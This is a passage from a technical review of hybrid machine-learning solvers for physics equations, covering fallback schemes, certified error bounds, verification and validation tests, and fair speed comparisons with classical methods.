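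The average weight in ICON was 0.67, but it would have been 0.35 if the columns there resembled the validation data. Heuer and colleagues take the difference as evidence of a considerable shift between the training data, which came from another climate model, and the inputs in ICON. Such a shift should lower the weight, but the weight rose because the network predicted smaller errors in ICON than on the validation data. Some of the increase may be legitimate, if ICON produces a larger share of calm columns that are easy to predict. Heuer and colleagues suspect, however, that the network's confidence is too high outside the training data.

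The fallback also does not explain why Heuer and colleagues' long runs were stable. Runs with the original networks became unstable after 1.5 to 3 years. After the team trained the networks further with random noise added to the inputs, both the blended scheme and the network alone completed 20 years.

Over 20 years, the blend was also practically no more accurate than the classical scheme, with errors in average rainfall by latitude of 0.380 and 0.382 millimetres a day. The difference was larger in a one-year test, where the error was 0.39 with the blend, 0.49 with the classical scheme and 0.60 with the network alone, but Heuer and colleagues had picked this blend from many candidates because it had the smallest error in that test. The blended model runs about half as fast as the classical one because it has to compute both schemes.

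Fallbacks have given clearer gains for radiation, where the network imitates a classical scheme and falling back to that scheme gives the exact output the network was trained to reproduce. *Effects of Cloud Microphysics on the Universal Performance* (2022) tested a radiation network with 14 cloud schemes that were not in its training data. Its errors were 9 to 41 percent larger than with the familiar scheme, and a compound parameterization, which adds a fallback to the network, reduced these errors by 27 to 50 percent.

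### Recomputing the cells that fail

A solver can avoid starting the fallback from a damaged state if it checks each new state before accepting it. Clain, Diot and Loubère (2011), in *A high-order finite volume method for hyperbolic systems*, introduced this approach for classical codes under the name MOOD, for multi-dimensional optimal order detection. One time step works as follows:

1. Compute a trial state with the most accurate formula in every cell.
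2. Test each cell. For a single equation, the new value must lie between the smallest and largest old values in the cell and its neighbours. For a gas, density and pressure must be positive.
3. Where a cell fails, return to the old state and recompute the fluxes at its faces with a less accurate but more robust formula.
4. Update every cell that shares those faces, and test again.

The last resort is a first-order scheme, which for a single equation always passes the test if the time step is short enough. Each failure moves at least one cell closer to that scheme, so the loop must end. Clain and colleagues prove that the final state satisfies the bounds. Their proof requires a cell that has reached the last resort to use first-order fluxes at all its faces. It does not depend on how the program computed the rejected values, so it would also apply to a learned flux.

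To preserve conservation, the code must replace fluxes rather than cell values. For example, in the ring with 4, 1, 3 and 2 units, let the first-order fluxes be a quarter of the difference between neighbours. A network returns the same fluxes except at the face between cells 2 and 3, where it sends 2 units to the right instead of 0.5 to the left. The trial state is then 2.75, −0.25, 4.75 and 2.75. Cells 2 and 3 fail the check, and replacing the flux between them gives 2.75, 2.25, 2.25 and 2.75, which still adds up to 10. Overwriting only the negative value with 2.25 would raise the total to 12.5. *Spectral Difference method with a posteriori limiting* (2024) also replaces fluxes and updates every cell that shares a recomputed flux.

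In classical codes, few cells need the fallback. *An almost fail-safe a-posteriori limited high-order CAT scheme* (2023) reports that 85 to 100 percent of cells kept the sixth-order formula, and *GP-MOOD* (2021) reports that fewer than 10 percent of cells usually fail. A learned flux might fail more often outside its training regime. The bounds would still hold, but the solver would be slower and less accurate because more of the domain would use the first-order scheme.

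### False alarms and errors that look ordinary

A simulation with a million cells and 10,000 time steps needs 10 billion checks of whether to trust the network. If the false alarm rate is one in a million, the run has 10,000 false alarms, or one per step on average. This hardly matters if each alarm only replaces the fluxes of one cell, but the run would be impractical if each alarm stopped the program and called an engineer.

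Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the network fails in 1,000 of the 10 billion decisions, and the detector catches 990 of these failures but also raises about 10,000 false alarms. Only 9 percent of its alarms are real. Ten failures still get through, and in Sarauer and colleagues' climate runs, a few bad values were enough to cause a crash. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more failures but also produce more false alarms.

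It is also hard to show that a false alarm rate is this low. If the threshold equals the largest score among n calibration cases, the conformal argument limits the false alarm probability to 1/(n + 1). Guaranteeing a rate of one in a million therefore takes about a million calibration cases, and guaranteeing no more than one false alarm per run takes about 10 billion. Neighbouring cells and successive time steps are too similar to count as separate cases.

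A detector will fail at any threshold if its score does not capture the relevant difference between the input and the training data. For example, a range check on the filter-scale Reynolds number would have accepted the most turbulent phase of Agdestein and Sanderse's decaying vortex. The vortex differed from the training data in its unresolved eddies, which a detector cannot measure directly because a coarse solver does not store them.

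## Guaranteed error bounds for a single result

For some equations, a program can calculate a guaranteed upper bound on the error of a single finished result without knowing the true solution. The bound holds whether the result came from a classical solver, a network or a guess. A novelty detector gives only indirect evidence about the error in a network's output, because it scores how familiar the input is.

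Checking a square root works the same way. The squares of 1.4142 and 1.4143 are about 1.99996 and 2.00024, so √2 must lie between those two numbers, however someone found them. An error certificate is the data that makes such a check possible for a differential equation.

### Two fields that enclose the true solution

The simplest case is steady conduction, of heat or of electricity. Let u be the electric potential in volts and σ the conductivity. Apart from its sign, the current is σ∇u, where ∇u is the slope of the potential. As much current flows into every region as out of it, so

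∇·(σ∇u) = 0.

The true potential has the prescribed values on the electrodes, and its current conserves charge. It is hard to find a field with both properties but easy to find one with either. An admissible potential v has the right electrode values, though its current σ∇v may create or destroy charge. An admissible current F conserves charge exactly and does not cross insulating walls, though it may not belong to any potential. William Prager and John Synge showed in 1947 that

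‖σ∇v − σ∇u‖² + ‖σ∇u − F‖² = ‖σ∇v − F‖²,

where ‖X‖² is the integral of |X|²/σ over the domain. The left side contains the squared errors of v and F, which nobody knows. The right side contains only the two known fields. Its square root, the gap η, is therefore an upper limit on both errors.

The identity is Pythagoras' theorem, so the proof only has to show that the two errors are at right angles, meaning that

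∫ ∇(v − u)·(σ∇u − F) = 0.

Integration by parts splits this integral into a volume term and a boundary term. The volume term vanishes because σ∇u and F both conserve charge. The boundary term vanishes on the electrodes, where v = u, and on the insulating walls, which no current crosses.

As an example, take a rod of length 1 and cross-section 1, with conductivity 1 in the left half and 3 in the right half. The ends are at 0 and 1 volt, and the true current is 1.5. Choose v = x, whose current is 1 on the left and 3 on the right, and F = 1.6. Then

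- squared error of v: ½ × 0.5²/1 + ½ × 1.5²/3 = 0.5
- squared error of F: ½ × 0.1²/1 + ½ × 0.1²/3 = 0.0067
- squared gap: ½ × 0.6²/1 + ½ × 1.4²/3 = 0.5067.

The gap is the sum of the two errors, as the theorem requires, but calculating it did not require the true current.

The two fields also bound the conductance G, the total current per volt. If V is the voltage and Φ the total current in F,

Φ²/‖F‖² ≤ G ≤ ‖σ∇v‖²/V².

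For the rod, this gives 1.5 ≤ G ≤ 2. The lower bound is exact here because a conserving current in one dimension must be constant.

The upper bound exceeds G by the squared error of v divided by V², and the lower bound is below G by a similar amount. The interval's relative width is therefore roughly the square of the ratio of η to the field norm. With a gap η of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ and a field norm of 0.10, the ratio is 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, and the relative width is about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

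### A checker that never runs the solver

Those numbers come from a simulation in Dovelos (2026), *Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models*. Pulsed field ablation kills diseased heart tissue with strong electric pulses from a catheter, and engineers use simulations to predict how deep the damage goes. In Dovelos's method, the solver returns an admissible potential and current. A separate checker compares them with a written specification of the geometry, conductivities and boundary values, then calculates the bounds.

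The current has to conserve charge exactly, but a list of rounded current values rarely does, so the solver returns a stream function ψ instead. The current through each edge of a cell is proportional to the difference in ψ between the edge's two ends, and these differences add up to zero around the cell. Any values of ψ therefore conserve charge, just as shared fluxes conserve mass.

The checker also tracks its own rounding errors by storing each number with a guaranteed error margin. Users have to trust the specification, about 800 lines of checking code, and two standard libraries. A faster version adds 600 lines and takes about a tenth as long as the solver.

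In the main example, the checker proves that the impedance (voltage divided by current) lies between 93.950274 and 93.950276 ohms. Local results are much less precise because η is a single number for the whole domain, so the bound has to allow for much of the error being concentrated in one place. In rings of tissue 0.25 millimetres wide, the interval for the average field strength is typically 2 percent wide, and up to 18 percent. These intervals are still narrow enough to prove that at 1,000 volts the lethal region, judged ring by ring, reaches a depth between 3.50 and 3.75 millimetres.

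On a good grid, a mesh study can give a tighter error estimate than a certified interval. When Dovelos refined the cells near the electrode's corners, the mesh study estimated local fields to about 0.00001 percent, while the certified intervals were ±0.3 percent and ±7 percent. On uniform grids, the results at the electrode's edge did not converge. An engineer who extrapolated from them anyway would have reported an error band of ±0.33 percent that excluded the true value. The certified interval, from 3,306 to 8,027 volts per centimetre, was too wide to be useful, but it contained the true value of about 5,670.

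### Wrong programs that converge

A mesh study compares a program only with itself, so it cannot detect that the program solves the wrong equations. Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, tested this by putting five one-line bugs into a correct program for the same catheter problem. The correct impedance is 93.95 ohms:

| Bug | Impedance reported (ohms) | Result of the check |
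|---|---|---|
| Top boundary insulated instead of grounded | 94.16 | Rejected |
| Voltage applied only to the electrode's bottom face | 390.9 | Rejected |
| Conductivities of tissue and blood swapped | 136.7 | Refuted: 88.62–93.98 |
| Weight for the cylindrical geometry missing | 0.393 | Refuted: 40.34–93.98 |
| Factor of 2π missing from the current | 590.0 | Refuted: 93.90–93.98 |

All five programs passed the mesh study. "Rejected" means the boundary values contradicted the specification, and "refuted" means the reported impedance was outside the certified interval. The insulated top changed the impedance by only 0.2 percent, and the check revealed it only by comparing the boundary values.

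These programs returned only a potential, so Dovelos used another program, the adapter, to find a conserving current. Finding it takes about as long as solving the original problem. The bounds hold even if the adapter is incorrect, but here its current supplied the upper bound on the impedance.

A wrong program can be harder to refute when it supplies both fields. In Dovelos's earlier paper, a solver with swapped conductivities reported 136.8 ohms, and the fields it supplied gave an interval of 88.6 to 220.9 ohms. That interval contained both the true value and the wrong one. Users therefore need to require a narrow interval, because a wrong result can easily lie inside a wide one.

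Dovelos also tested three programs written by language models. One was correct, and the checker certified its impedance to within 0.1 percent. Another never solved the equations properly, and its impedance was wrong by a factor of 1.5 million. It still passed the mesh study, but its certified interval ran from nearly zero to 94 ohms, which left its result unsupported. The third crashed. The eight programs tested are too few to show how often such errors occur.

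As a test of independence, the finite element package FEniCSx solved the problem on the same grid, and its solution received the same bounds as the one from Dovelos's solver. However, the checker, the solver and the adapter all use the same code to locate the boundary points, so an error in that code could affect all three.

### Certificates for networks that replace the whole solve

Dovelos then applied the unchanged checker to neural networks that predict the complete solution. The most successful networks combine patterns extracted from earlier solutions. Dovelos calculated the potential and stream function for 17 ratios of blood to tissue conductivity and extracted six typical patterns from each field. A small network predicted how much of each pattern to use at a new ratio. A similar network also took the electrode's length as input and used twelve patterns from 64 solutions. The code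 sets the boundary values exactly, so every prediction is an admissible pair of fields.

For comparison, Dovelos calculated 90 percent conformal intervals, which are calibrated on the network's past errors:

| Inputs | Tests | Certified width of the impedance | Conformal intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductivity ratio | 6 inside the training range | 0.002% or less | 5 |
| Conductivity ratio | 6 outside | 0.8–15% | 0 |
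| Ratio and electrode length | 12 inside the training range | 0.002% or less | 12 |
| Ratio and electrode length | 8 outside | 0.3–25% | 0 |

All 32 certified intervals contained the true impedance. They were at most 0.0021 percent wide inside the training range and widened outside it because the gap between the two fields grew. The conformal guarantee does not extend to inputs outside the training range, and the conformal intervals covered none of the 14 tests there, where errors were at least nine times the calibrated margin.

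The network with one input also predicted the impedance directly, as a single number. That prediction was wrong by up to 0.9 percent inside the training range and by 19 to 140 percent outside it, and the checker refuted it in every test. An engineer should therefore calculate the impedance from the certified fields.

Fourier neural operators, which process whole fields partly as sums of waves, were much harder to certify. Dovelos trained one to predict both fields on the checker's grid. With 1 volt applied, its median error at the grid points was 0.36 millivolts in a typical test. But the certified intervals for the impedance were at least a thousand times as wide as the impedance.

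The explanation is that the bound depends on slopes. Some of the grid's cells are only a nanometre thick, so an error of 0.1 millivolts between their two sides creates a false field of 100,000 volts per metre. Thousands of these cells lie far from the electrode's corners, because the fine grid lines needed at the corners cross the whole domain. Dovelos therefore moved the output to a mesh of 12,911 triangles with tiny cells only near the corners, and then changed the training loss to measure errors in slope:

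| Version of the operator | Certified width inside the training range |
|---|---|
| Checker's grid, loss on grid-point values | 1,000–3,500 times the impedance |
| Checker's grid, loss on slopes | 110–220 times the impedance |
| Triangle mesh, no retraining | 2.8–5.1% |
| Triangle mesh, loss on slopes | 0.89–1.37% |
| The same with twice as many waves in each direction | 0.57–0.84% |

Using four times as many training solutions barely changed the widths of the intervals. Outside the training range, the best version's intervals still had widths ranging from 9 percent of the impedance to 42 times the impedance.

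The time saved is also small. A prediction takes 0.27 seconds and a FEniCSx solution takes 0.7 seconds, but both need the same 1.1-second check. The interval for the FEniCSx solution is more than 200,000 times narrower than the prediction's. Dovelos expects worthwhile savings only on larger problems, where solving takes much longer than checking.

### Applying the two-field bound to hybrid solvers

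Although these networks replace the whole solve, the checker uses only the final fields, so it would work equally well for a hybrid solver of the same equation. In a finite volume code with a learned flux, the shared face fluxes provide a conserving current once the net flow out of every cell is exactly zero, and the code can reconstruct a potential from the cell values.

The pressure equation in incompressible flow has a similar form, with a source term that the second field must balance exactly. A certificate for it would also cover the discretization error, which a tolerance on the discrete residual does not. But the source term comes from velocities computed earlier, so the certificate would not cover errors in those velocities.

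One of Dovelos's tests came close to a hybrid solver by applying five classical sweeps to the neural operator's prediction. This reduced the certified width to 0.12–0.31 percent inside the training range. The same sweeps starting from zero gave no useful bound, so the network contributed. But a conjugate gradient solver with multigrid reached 0.0014 percent from zero in three iterations. Starting it from the network's prediction saved one iteration, or 0.18 seconds, which is less time than the prediction took.

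Exact conservation matters here because a small violation can ruin the bound. Another classical formula, the functional majorant, accepts a current y that does not quite conserve charge and adds a penalty:

error of v ≤ ‖σ∇v − y‖ + constant × ‖∇·y‖.

Dovelos tested this on an accurate classical solution, with a current obtained by simple averaging. The first term was about as small as η, but the penalty was 3,100, compared with a field norm of 0.10. Nearly all of the penalty came from two one-nanometre cells where the electrode meets an insulator. A better current would have reduced the penalty, and an exactly conserving current removes it.

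### Bounds based on the residual

Other methods put the computed solution back into the differential equation and measure the residual. They then need a stability constant, which determines how large an error a given residual can cause.

How the method measures the residual strongly affects how tight the error bound is. For the equation −u″ = a on 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, with u fixed at both ends, a residual of sin(πx) causes an error of up to 0.1. A residual of sin(100πx) is just as large but oscillates faster, and it causes an error of only up to 0.00001. A bound based on the residual's maximum size is 0.125 in both cases, which is close to the actual error for the slow oscillation but far too large for the fast one.

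Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban (2025), in *A Posteriori Certification of PDE Approximations with Particular Application to Neural Networks*, avoid this with a dual norm, which gives less weight to fast oscillations. If r is the residual, their starting point is

c‖r‖ ≤ error ≤ C‖r‖.

Their method needs only the solver's output values at chosen points. The equation must have exactly one solution, which must depend continuously on the data, and the user must know or estimate the constants c and C. For steady conduction, C is 1 divided by the smallest conductivity. The theory covers elliptic problems, such as steady conduction, and parabolic problems, such as time-dependent heat flow.

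Calculating a dual norm means solving another differential equation, which is difficult on a complicated shape. Ernst and colleagues therefore calculate the upper bound on a simpler shape that encloses the domain and the lower bound on a simpler shape inside it. The program still approximates the norm with finitely many test functions, which can underestimate it. Unlike Dovelos's interval, the computed upper bound therefore also depends on how accurately the program approximates the norm.

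*Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, by Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), uses the network's weights as well. Their program passes lower and upper limits through each layer. If a lies between 0 and 1 and b lies between 2 and 3, for instance, then 2a − b must lie between −3 and 0. Repeating this for the output and its derivatives limits the residual everywhere, including between grid points, where an ordinary test would miss it. A stability formula then turns the residual into an error bound:

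| Equation | Actual error | Guaranteed bound |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson, one dimension (largest error) | 0.0031 | 0.016 |
| Poisson, two dimensions (largest error) | 0.0049 | 0.37 |
| Helmholtz (largest error) | 0.0007 | 18 |
| Burgers (root-mean-square error) | 0.0024 | 1.0 |

The bounds on the residual were tight, so most of the looseness comes from the stability formulas. The Helmholtz test was close to resonance, where a small disturbance at the right frequency can cause a very large response. The formula must allow for a disturbance at that frequency, even though the network's actual error was small.

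The method requires a known equation, and the calculations do not yet account for rounding. Hsiang and colleagues also applied it to a weather network with 572.5 million parameters. They proved that the network's highest forecast temperature anywhere in California on one July afternoon was at most 47.24 °C, close to the 47.19 °C found at sampled points. The proof does not limit the forecast's error relative to the actual weather.

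### Bounds proved before the network is trained

BEACONS, the framework of Gorard and colleagues, aims to bound errors even far outside the training data. For equations such as Burgers', a program can trace how the starting profile moves and work out in advance where the solution will remain smooth. A known theorem then says that for a function of d variables with n continuous derivatives, some network with N neurons in one hidden layer has a largest error proportional to

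N^(−n/d).

If the solution has two variables and two continuous derivatives, using four times as many neurons reduces this error to a quarter. At a shock, the solution jumps and has no continuous derivative, so extra neurons do not help. BEACONS therefore combines several simple networks in a way that reduces the error from the jump.

The difficulty is that the theorem only says that such a network exists. Training may not find it, and the proof does not examine the trained weights. This is weaker than the paper's claim to guarantee correctness outside the training data. These are the proved bounds and the largest observed errors after training on the first third of each simulation:

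| Test | Layers | Proved bound | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving step | 6 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Moving step | 8 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Moving disc | 8 | 1.26 | 0.94 |
| Burgers' equation | 6 | 1.48 | 1.03 |
| Burgers' equation | 8 | 1.26 | 0.99 |

The errors stayed below the bounds, but the bounds are very loose. The moving step takes only the values 0 and 1, so answering ½ everywhere would give a largest error of only 0.5. Largest error is a harsh measure near a jump, though, because a tiny shift in the jump's position produces an error close to 1. The BEACONS networks predicted the step's speed well, and at the end of the run their average errors were less than half those of ordinary networks of the same size. These test results are useful evidence of accuracy, but they are not part of the proof. For gas dynamics, the bounds also depend on the unproved assumption that the solver that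 generated the training data is correct.

### Why bounds grow over time

In a time-dependent problem, a residual at one moment causes an error that the equation may then amplify. Let ε(t) be the size of the error, δ an upper limit on the residual, and μ the fastest rate at which two nearby solutions can separate. Then

dε/dt ≤ με + δ.

If the starting state is exact, this gives

ε(t) ≤ δ × (exp(μt) − 1)/μ.

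For a residual of 10⁻⁶, the bound after 20 time units depends almost entirely on μ:

| Growth rate μ | Error bound |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.000001 |
| 0 | 0.00002 |
| 1 | 485 |

Heat flow in a rod with fixed end temperatures has a negative growth rate, so earlier errors shrink and the bound stays useful. If the growth rate is 1 instead, the bound exceeds 0.01 after 9.2 time units. Making the residual a thousand times smaller only delays this to 16.1 time units.

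*Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov, 2026) shows that the choice of μ can greatly change the error bound. Physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) are trained to make an equation's residual small. Earlier bounds for them used the Lipschitz constant, which treats any difference between two nearby solutions' rates of change as growth in the gap between them. In one test, the solution rotated at a rate of 20, but nearby solutions separated at a rate of only 0.35. The Lipschitz bound on the final error was 57 million, the bound based on the separation rate was 0.023, and the actual error was 0.0006.

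They also prove lower bounds on the error. In another test, the actual error of 0.039 lay between bounds of 0.033 and 0.060. The basic lower bound is zero when the starting state is exact, but for linear systems the direction of the residual can give a better one.

Huseynov and colleagues prove these results only for ordinary differential equations and discuss partial differential equations in a remark. A solver's equations on a fixed grid are a system of ordinary differential equations, but a bound for that system would leave out the discretization error. The user also has to know a limit on the residual that holds at all times, and a region that contains both the true and the computed solution.

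A sharper choice of μ cannot solve the problem for chaotic flows, because nearby solutions actually separate. Hsiang and colleagues ran a network on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation for 25 steps. Its certified residual stayed below 10 for eight steps, then jumped to about 100,000 within three more. The jump showed that the prediction had failed, but the error bound from the stability formula grows too fast to be useful, even for an accurate run.

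The two-field identity relies on the symmetry of steady conduction, which is lost when a fluid carries its own momentum. At a shock in the flow, the derivatives in the differential equation do not exist in the ordinary sense, so the residual cannot be bounded at every point.

### A certificate cannot vouch for a learned closure

Every bound in this section concerns the equations in the specification. If those equations include a learned closure, the certificate can only show that the solver solved them accurately. In the earlier example, where a wrong closure made the rod 25 percent too hot, a certificate could still prove that the computed temperatures match the exact solution of those equations to eight digits.

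Dovelos's work includes a real example of this limitation. For a catheter with two electrodes at 500 volts, the certified depth of the damage is 2.75 to 3.00 millimetres. A published model gives 2.28, and the average depth measured in living hearts is 2.25, with a standard deviation of 0.85. The certified answer is farther from the measured average than the uncertified one, although it is within one standard deviation of it. The certificate rules out numerical error in Dovelos's calculation, so the disagreement must come from the physical assumptions or the other model's calculation.

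Some learned closures might still allow a guaranteed error bound for the modified equations. Dovelos notes that the two-field method extends to materials whose conductivity rises with the field. A closure for channel flow has the same kind of structure if its stress depends only on the shear and never falls as the shear increases. But Zhang and Karniadakis's bound on the distance to the true flow uses the true flow's residual in the modified equations, which nobody can calculate for a new design.

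A specification can also contain a range instead of a single value. Dovelos combined 17 certificates to cover every ratio of blood to tissue conductivity from 1.7 to 3.75, and the depth at 1,000 volts still lay between 3.50 and 3.75 millimetres. This works because the conditions on the two fields do not involve the conductivity, so a weighted mean of two certificates is admissible for every ratio in between. An engineer with a justified limit on a closure's error could try the same. However, a closure returns a different value at every point, and in Wu, Xiao and colleagues' channel even a tiny stress error could cause a large error in the velocity. The limit would therefore have to be extremely tight and come from measurements or finer simulations, because the certificate cannot provide it.

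## Testing a hybrid solver before it is used

Certificates and fallbacks protect individual runs, but engineers also need to test the program as a whole before they rely on a hybrid solver. Verification checks whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks whether those equations describe the physical system. For a heated rod, an engineer would verify the program against an exact solution of the heat equation and validate it against thermometer readings from the rod.

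*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) adapts both practices to learned models, including hybrid solvers. Verification starts with problems whose answers are known, which a developer can make by choosing the answer first. For example, putting u = sin(πx) into −u″ = s gives the source s = π² sin(πx). The developer feeds this source to the program, compares the output with sin(πx) and checks that the error shrinks at the expected rate on finer grids. The developer then estimates the error on realistic problems, where no exact answer is available. Validation comes last and requires measurements that the developer did not use for training or tuning.

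### A good match can hide two errors

A learned corrector blurs this distinction because it can compensate for grid error and missing physics at the same time. Suppose a coarse grid makes the simulated rod 3° too cold, and ignoring heat loss to the air makes it 5° too hot. A corrector trained on thermometer readings learns to subtract 2°, and the result matches the readings exactly.

The match fails if either error changes. Halving the cell width reduces the grid error of a second-order scheme from 3° to 0.75°. If the network still subtracts 2°, the rod is 5 − 0.75 − 2 = 2.25° too hot, so the finer grid makes the result worse. If a fan instead doubles the effect of the heat loss, the rod on the original grid is 10 − 3 − 2 = 5° too hot.

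How serious this is depends on the training data. Kochkov and colleagues trained their network on finer simulations of the same equations, so it only had to correct errors from the coarse grid. Comparing its results with a fine simulation is therefore a verification test. The climate correction that Sanford and colleagues tested is harder to interpret because its reference simulation resolved storms that the coarse model can only approximate, so the network corrected errors from the grid and the physics together. To find errors that cancel each other, an engineer has to change the grid and the physical conditions separately.

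### A test sequence with pass criteria

The tests below begin with the cheapest, so that a programming error doesn't waste a long run.

| Test | Pass criterion | Lost guarantee it can reveal | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network switched off | Results match the classical code to rounding and converge at the expected order | Any guarantee broken by a programming error in the classical part | How the network behaves |
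| Random weights | Every hard constraint holds at every step | Conservation, boundary values or admissible states that depend on training | Accuracy, or stability with the trained weights |
| Trained weights, with budgets | Changes in mass, momentum and energy equal the boundary fluxes plus known sources | Conservation, and stability if energy grows without a source | Whether mass and energy are in the right place |
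| Each boundary type | Values and fluxes match the specification to rounding | Boundary conditions | Whether a learned wall friction is right |
| Long run | The run lasts at least as long as the intended use, and its statistics stay within a set range | Stability and admissible states | Longer runs or other starting states |
| One change at a time | The error stays below that of the same solver with the network off | Convergence, if the grid changes; otherwise accuracy outside the training regime | The effect of several changes together |
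| Several training seeds | The network from every seed passes all the tests above | Stability or a unique solution that depended on luck | Whether the network is safe in untested conditions |

Engineers should write down the thresholds before the first run. A developer who tries 20 unrelated measures of success, each with a 5 percent chance of looking good by luck, has a 64 percent chance that at least one will. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, suggest that researchers preregister their experiments for this reason. The right threshold depends on the purpose. Jakeman and colleagues give the example of a sea-level forecast for 2100 that must be precise to 1 percent of its mean value, and note that aircraft design may demand much greater precision.

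A hybrid solver can be tested with its network switched off or with random weights in the network. Switching off a corrector means setting its output to zero, but a classical formula has to replace a learned flux, because nothing moves between cells without a flux.

Testing the solver with random network weights distinguishes hard constraints from properties that the network has merely learned. Ten steps are usually enough. Freshly initialised networks often return small numbers, so the developer should also multiply their raw outputs by a large factor to push them towards their limits. A single violation shows that the constraint is not hard or that the code contains an error. But even if 100 random networks all pass, the true failure rate could be about 3 percent, so the test does not replace a proof.

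Random weights can also test the training code. Jakeman and colleagues suggest generating artificial data from a model with randomly chosen weights, training a second model on those data, and checking whether it recovers the first model's predictions.

In double precision, a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ of the total at each of 100,000 steps adds up to at most 10⁻¹¹ of the total, so engineers should investigate any drift above 10⁻¹⁰ in a quantity that should be conserved exactly. The momentum budget has to include the forces on the walls. Engineers should also check the budget of each cell, because a global correction can fix the total by moving mass across the domain.

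A closed box of gas at rest, with uniform pressure and no gravity, is a simple test of how the solver handles walls. In the exact solution, nothing changes, so any motion above rounding error comes from the solver. Inlets, outlets and fixed temperatures each need their own small test.

A long run without failure is weak evidence that a solver is stable, because a disturbance may be growing slowly. The ripple in the earlier example grew by 0.1 percent per step and was still easy to overlook after 10,000 steps. Plotting the energy of the shortest waves on a logarithmic scale can reveal the problem much earlier, because steady exponential growth appears as a rising straight line. In a chaotic flow, the engineer should compare averages and energy spectra with the reference, since individual eddies will differ even if the solver is accurate. For a steady flow, the equivalent test is to start the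 solver from many different velocity fields, as Zhang and Karniadakis did.

A hybrid solver needs separate tests for changes in physical parameters, geometry, boundary type and grid size. Gueyffier's supersonic solver, for example, improved on a new obstacle but got much worse at a new Mach number. The six pairs of changes also need testing, because a solver can handle each change alone but fail when two are combined.

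When these tests use a finer simulation as the reference, they can only verify how well the solver reproduces the equations. Validation requires measurements, which are often missing for the conditions that matter most. Jakeman and colleagues illustrate this with the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. Engineers can calibrate a model of the glacier on measured surface speeds and validate it against how fast the grounding line (where the ice begins to float) moved over the last decade. But the model is meant to predict ice loss by 2100, for which no measurements exist.

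Huang and colleagues require at least three training seeds, with confidence intervals, for their highest grade of evidence. Three seeds are too few to detect occasional instability reliably. If one training run in five produces an unstable solver, there is a 51 percent chance that three runs will all produce stable ones. With ten runs, the chance falls to 11 percent. Jakeman and colleagues recommend varying the training sample as well as the seed.

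Repeated training runs test the training method, but the engineer will use the network from only one run, and that network has to pass every test itself. If the developer chose it because it did best in these tests, it also needs new tests, because its good scores may be partly luck.

### Comparing with a good classical solver

A solver that passes every test may still not be worth using. The usual argument for a hybrid solver is speed, and the evidence for speed is often poor. McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 82 papers that used machine learning to solve fluid-related equations and compared its speed or cost with a standard method. Of these, 76 reported that the learned method was better. They judged each comparison by two rules:

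- Both methods must have the same accuracy or the same running time.
- The classical method must be an efficient one for the problem.

Sixty of the 76 papers broke at least one rule, two were doubtful and 14 passed. The papers that passed tended to report smaller gains.

Comparing solvers at different accuracies can greatly exaggerate a speedup. Suppose a second-order solver in two dimensions takes 100 seconds and has an error of 0.1 percent, while a learned solver takes 1 second and has an error of 1.6 percent. With cells four times as wide, the classical solver has a sixteenth as many cells and needs a quarter as many time steps, so it takes about 1.6 seconds. Its error rises to 1.6 percent. At equal accuracy, the learned solver is therefore about 1.6 times faster, not 100.

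McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger classical methods, which beat the learned solver in seven. Three of the ten concern hybrid solvers discussed earlier:

| Hybrid solver | Original claim | Stronger classical method | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochkov and colleagues | Up to 80 times faster | Pseudo-spectral, which represents the flow as a sum of waves | Slightly slower |
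| Bar-Sinai and colleagues | 4–8 times fewer unknowns | Discontinuous Galerkin | 2–4 times fewer unknowns |
| Hsieh and colleagues | 2–3 times faster | Direct elimination | About 1,000 times slower |

These are simple problems in one or two dimensions on regular domains, where very fast classical methods exist. A pseudo-spectral method suits a periodic box but not the flow around an aircraft, so the results do not show that a hybrid solver would perform worse than a classical one there. The audit also excluded large-eddy simulation, Reynolds-averaged equations, weather and climate, and its search ended in April 2023. It therefore does not cover most of the closures and atmospheric models in the preceding sections.

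Negative results also seem to go unreported. In a random sample, 94.8 percent of the 232 abstracts that mentioned the method's performance gave only positive results. McGreivy and Hakim also looked at 60 papers on physics-informed networks, which are known to be slower than standard solvers for this kind of problem. Only 8 percent gave a speed comparison in the abstract, compared with 80 percent of the 76 papers that claimed an advantage. They consider this evidence of biased reporting but not proof.

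### An evidence ladder for learned solvers

In their review, Huang and colleagues rank evidence for a learned solver in five steps, from weakest to strongest:

1. The training loss is low.
2. The error is low on new cases from the training regime, compared with an independent reference.
3. The error is low after a change in conditions that matches the intended use.
4. The solver beats a well-tuned classical method at equal accuracy, with all computing time counted.
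5. The solver works inside the complete application, with error control or a classical fallback.

Evidence at one step does not establish a claim at a higher step. Claims about structure, such as conservation, symmetry or stability, are separate from these steps. Accuracy does not prove them, so they need direct tests, such as the random-weight and budget tests.

The ladder fits hybrid solvers less well than networks that replace a whole solver. Both an offline score and an online test in familiar conditions would count as evidence from the training regime, although the online test is much stronger. For learned corrections and closures, Huang and colleagues therefore also ask for long runs, physical diagnostics and a record of stability failures.

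They consider learned discretizations and corrections the best-supported kind of hybrid solver, partly because published work reports speedups at equal accuracy. They cite two papers for these speedups, one by Kochkov and colleagues and one by Bar-Sinai and colleagues. McGreivy and Hakim found that both papers used weak baselines, so the case for speed is weaker than this ranking suggests.

### How many runs repay the training

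Even a real speedup saves nothing until it has repaid the cost of preparing the network:

break-even number of runs = (time to generate data + time to train) / time saved per run.

Huang and colleagues' break-even figure of about 30,000 solves, cited earlier, comes from Fourier neural operators that replace the whole solver for Darcy flow, the seepage of fluid through a porous material. No network with an error below 1 percent broke even sooner. On the coarsest grid, preparation took only about four minutes, but the classical solver needed only 8.9 milliseconds per solve, of which the network saved 8.2. The study covers one two-dimensional equation, and its comparison favours the network, which ran on a graphics processor while the classical solver ran on a single processor core.

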